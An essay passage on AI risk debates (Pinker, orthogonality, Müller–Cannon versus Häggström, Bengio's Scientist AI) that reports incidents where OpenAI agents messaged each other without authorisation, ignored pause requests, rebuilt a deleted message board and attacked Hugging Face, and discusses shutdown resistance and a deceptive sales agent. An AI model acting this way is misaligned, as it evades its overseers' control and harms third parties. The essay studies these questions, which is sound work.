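Both explanations can be partly true. People will always make some mistakes when they set up tests, and the resulting harm depends on what the systems are able and inclined to do. We can still attribute the danger to how people used AI, as Gärdenfors does, if "use" includes honest mistakes by experts at a leading AI company. But the tool view is then much less reassuring, because avoiding deliberate misuse would not be enough to prevent such harm.

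### How quickly people intervened

The incidents also test the claim that people can step in when something goes wrong. People did step in, and none of the incidents came close to a takeover. The agents weren't perfectly organised either, and OpenAI describes some of them getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to pause.

But the intervention was slow. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May. In late May, one of its teams noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Their repairs happened to delete the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had built a new one, and OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI began stopping the agents only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed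 the attack.

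## Judging whether common sense would keep a capable AI from harm

Other people expect AI systems to acquire common sense and think this will make them safe. They argue that a system clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it to. The best-known defender of this argument is Steven Pinker, whom Häggström also criticises for taking comfort in the silly mistakes of today's systems. The two arguments are consistent, because the one about silly mistakes concerns present systems and the one about common sense concerns very advanced ones. But neither covers a system in between that is capable enough to do serious harm but not sensible enough to avoid it.

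### Pinker's argument

People who worry about AI often describe a system that takes an order too literally. Told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, it floods a town. Told to make paper clips, it turns everything into paper clips, including people. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require two implausible combinations:

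- people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI, but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it
- an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains, but too stupid to see what a request means.

Pinker argues that understanding a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He says a robot told to kill the light would shoot the lamp only in a television comedy. Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, adds that nobody would build a machine with a single goal and no regard for anything else, noting that even his food processor has a safety guard.

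On a 2017 panel in Brussels with Häggström, Pinker said the solution was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström replied in 2019 that giving an AI system goals close enough to ours is difficult and easy to get wrong in subtle ways. The CoinRun agent is a small-scale example of how a system can end up with a senseless goal that nobody chose.

Pinker has also lost some confidence in testing. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, September 2026), he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Decoder. If companies are that reckless, the first of his two combinations looks less implausible. He now lists AI agents without proper constraints among the real dangers, along with bioterrorism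 and cyberattacks, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He still maintains that predictions of doom may do more harm than good.

In an earlier essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that pessimists overlook the norms and institutions that restrain technology. Rich countries have long been able to put government cameras in every bedroom, for instance, but democracies have not done so. This is a good reply to people who think whatever is technically possible will happen. It works less well against worries about goals that a system picks up by accident, because a norm against building something can only restrain people who know they are building it.

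Pinker's case also sits uneasily with his description of intelligence as a collection of separate skills, each requiring its own knowledge. If that description is right, a system might be superb at chemistry and poor at interpreting requests, and that combination would not be absurd. His critic Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, provides better support for Pinker's claim than Pinker's own theory does. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. Systems that are better at one thing tend to be better at the others, so a system capable of taking over would probably understand requests quite well too. Alexander was arguing that AI will go on to surpass people, and he puts the probability of human extinction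 from AI at 20 per cent. Pinker continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay on intelligence, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### The orthogonality thesis

Even if Pinker is right that a very capable system would know exactly what people meant, it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states this point as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" here means that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions on the two axes of a graph.

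Pinker says nearly the same thing in Popular Science, where he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that people want to dominate one another because evolution gave them that desire along with their intelligence. He concludes that a clever machine need not be a conqueror, but the same premise implies that it need not be kind. Pinker could answer that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals, as he says elsewhere in the article, but a system can only weigh the goals it has. If the dam controller's goals don't include keeping the townspeople from drowning, it has no conflict to resolve, however well it understands that they would object.

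Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths.

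The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to build a dangerous one. Bostrom adds a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to explain why a wide range of goals could lead to similar behaviour. An agent is more likely to achieve nearly any long-term goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. This partly answers Pinker's point about evolution, because an agent could resist being switched off without any instinct for dominance.

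People dispute how well this describes real systems. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that the idea has been defined too vaguely to make real predictions, and criticises its use in explaining the attack on Hugging Face. Arepo doesn't claim to be an expert, but Bostrom's wording is loose, since he says only that "many" intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue such means.

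### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for extinction risk contains a mistake. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

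Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human thinking and more. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal that somebody else has set. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid, so they try using the same meaning in both premises.

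If both are about general intelligence, they see no reason to believe the second. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life, and a superintelligent system should be able to ask that too.

If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise is in trouble. Chess programs are already far better than people at reaching their goal, but they know nothing beyond the board and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that someone could unplug it. Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to do that would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts that it could and could not have if the argument were right. Some of them are:

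| Thoughts the program has | Thoughts it never has |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than winning at Go |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal |

They consider the line between the columns arbitrary. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They add that they may be wrong and that the stakes justify further work.

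### Knowing what is right without caring

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider every thought in the right-hand column, since people can, but it might not accept them. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false when the killing doesn't change the number of wins.

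One could define "bad" independently of the program's goal, for example as "against the Ten Commandments". The program could then work out that killing everyone is bad in this sense, but Häggström expects it to react with "Yes, but so what", because its goal concerns Go, not the commandments.

Häggström has a further reason to doubt that reflection would change a system's final goal. Suppose a system that wants as many paper clips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paper clips each would produce, and by that standard, changing its goal is nearly always a bad idea. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the system switches to protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips if it does. The system then changes its goal because doing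 so will leave more paper clips in existence.

Häggström admits that this reasoning could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical about it. If its probability is t, and the risk without it is r, the overall risk is at least (1 − t) × r, which is above zero unless t is 1 or r is 0. Even if the Tall Order holds, it might not protect us. If the moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human beings with something that experiences more of it.

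### Where the exchange stands

Häggström has the stronger argument about meanings, and Müller and Cannon's own illustration supports it. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army's general who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general takes a wider view than the soldier, but she gives up the battle for the sake of the war, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether the war is worth winning. Considering more ways to reach a goal is different from questioning the goal, so the line in the table is less arbitrary than it seems.

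One weakness of Häggström's reply is that it assumes the system has a fixed final goal against which it judges everything, including proposals to change that goal. He acknowledges that this is slightly circular, because the possibility of such stable goals is part of the theory he is defending. People don't seem to work that way, which he attributes to our confusion about what we want. But a neural network that learned from human writing and from millions of scores might be at least as confused. Nobody wrote a final goal into it, and researchers don't know whether it has one.

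The exchange therefore shows that a system could understand human morality perfectly and still ignore it. It does not establish how likely developers are to build such a system. Häggström estimates the risk at about 10 per cent over the next hundred years, for other reasons that he sets out in a book.

### What language models add

Language models have changed the dispute because they can usually explain what a request means. When asked how to keep a reservoir at a constant level, a good one will mention the people downstream without a reminder. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in the forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this ability should make people more optimistic. Researchers had long worried that nobody could write down human values precisely enough for a machine. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as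 most people, and that developers could use such judgments to guide other systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done much to spread the older worry, and some of his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He argued that people now had a usable description of their values outside the system they wanted to control, which many had expected to be hard to get.

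Both sides seem partly right. The fear that a machine will shoot the lamp is much weaker than it was, and a system that understands requests can also ask when one is unclear. But a model's judgment of what is good helps only if training makes another system act on that judgment. Training that rewards whatever the judging model approves of may also reward answers that merely look good to that model.

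A system can also recognise a problem and carry on anyway, as GLM-5.1 often did with SaliTrap's impossible requests. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did the same, although they had noted that the attack was probably unauthorised. Their written reasoning may not show what caused their behaviour, but if it is roughly accurate, more common sense about what OpenAI wanted would not have stopped them, because they had already worked that out.

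Developers train language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the models usually do. But the incidents show that understanding an instruction does not guarantee that a system will follow it, so Pinker's argument can't establish safety by itself.

### Defining intention and deception

To judge whether an agent harmed someone on purpose, we have to distinguish what it intended from the side effects of its actions. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, 2023) draws this distinction causally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome explains why it chose one course of action over another. This is the case if the other course would have served the agent's goals just as well had the outcome been guaranteed either way.

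Suppose an AI agent sells used cars and earns 100 points for each sale. It knows that one car has a faulty gearbox. If it tells a customer that the gearbox is sound, she believes it, buys the car and repeats the claim to her brother. If it says nothing about the gearbox, she leaves and the agent earns no points.

| What we imagine happening anyway | Points for saying nothing | Did the agent intend it? |
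|---|---|---|
| The customer believes the gearbox is sound | 100 | Yes |
| Only the brother believes the gearbox is sound | 0 | No |

The seller makes its statement to give the customer a false belief, and the brother's false belief is a side effect. Ward and co-authors count it as deception when an agent intentionally causes someone to have a false belief that the agent does not hold itself, so the seller deceives the customer. If its records had wrongly listed the gearbox as sound, it would have misled her by mistake.

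This definition doesn't require consciousness. Ward and co-authors infer beliefs from behaviour, so the customer believes the gearbox is sound if she acts as she would after seeing that it was. By this standard an AI agent can have intentions, which contradicts Gärdenfors's claim that such systems have none of their own, unless he means something more by the word. The test is hard to apply outside small examples because it requires a causal model of the situation and knowledge of the agent's payoff, which no tester has for a chatbot.

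### What causal reasoning adds to danger and safety

An agent has to predict the effects of its actions to make plans, and manipulating people requires the same kind of prediction. Sales records may show that customers who receive flattering messages buy more, but salespeople might be flattering customers who are already keen. An agent that could tell whether the flattery increased sales would be better at exploiting it. But a system can also find out which messages work without understanding why, by sending different ones to a million people at random.

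The same ability helps an agent avoid harm. The dam controller can't spare the town unless it can predict that opening the gates would cause a flood. A safety check also has to predict what an action would cause. If it relied on association alone, it might approve giving everyone the drug from Bareinboim and colleagues' example, which looked beneficial in the records but would kill most patients. Causal reasoning makes an agent better at pursuing its goals, so whether it adds more to danger or to safety depends largely on what those goals are and on who can check the agent's plans.

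Working out afterwards who or what was responsible for a harm requires counterfactuals. The obvious test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent's action. In Pearl's firing squad, this test wrongly implies that neither rifleman, A or B, caused the death, because either man's shot was enough to kill. Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed definitions of causation that handle such cases by also considering what A's shot would have changed if B had not fired. The attack by about 700 agents raises a similar problem, since it would probably have gone ahead with any one of them missing.

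### An AI that explains without acting

If understanding is useful and goals are the problem, one could try to build a system that understands the world without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Neither of the two main parts of their "Scientist AI" would pursue a goal in the world. One would produce theories, including causal ones, to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

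The system would keep all the plausible theories and weigh them by their probability instead of keeping only the most probable one. The researcher's records fitted both the pill world and the habit world, so if the two theories are equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after any number of such records. If everyone were given the pill, 80 per cent of people would be healthy under the pill theory and 50 per cent under the habit theory, so the system would put the probability that a random person is healthy at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. It could also report that the theories give different predictions and suggest a trial to decide between them. A system that had kept only the pill theory would answer 0.8 without warning that another theory also fits the records.

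Bengio and his co-authors want to use such a system for research and as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Keeping several theories makes the estimate more cautious. If a theory with a probability of 10 per cent predicts disaster with certainty, the estimated risk is at least 10 per cent, even if the leading theory predicts no disaster.

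The obvious objection is that people could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could write a short program that lists possible actions, uses the system to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, carries out the most promising one and repeats the process. The Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would pursue a goal, and better answers would make it more capable. Developers already build agents from language models in much the same way.

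There are strong reasons to build agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents are more useful than systems that only give advice, because people don't have to carry out the advice themselves. Agents can also choose what to try next and learn from the results. A Scientist AI that relied on people to run its experiments would learn more slowly, so a company using one might fall behind a less scrupulous competitor.

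A Scientist AI could still be used as a guardrail despite this objection. A company that wants to control its own agents has no reason to turn the guardrail into another agent, and it could restrict who may question it. But however well the system understood causes, the design wouldn't stop people who got hold of it from turning it into an agent.
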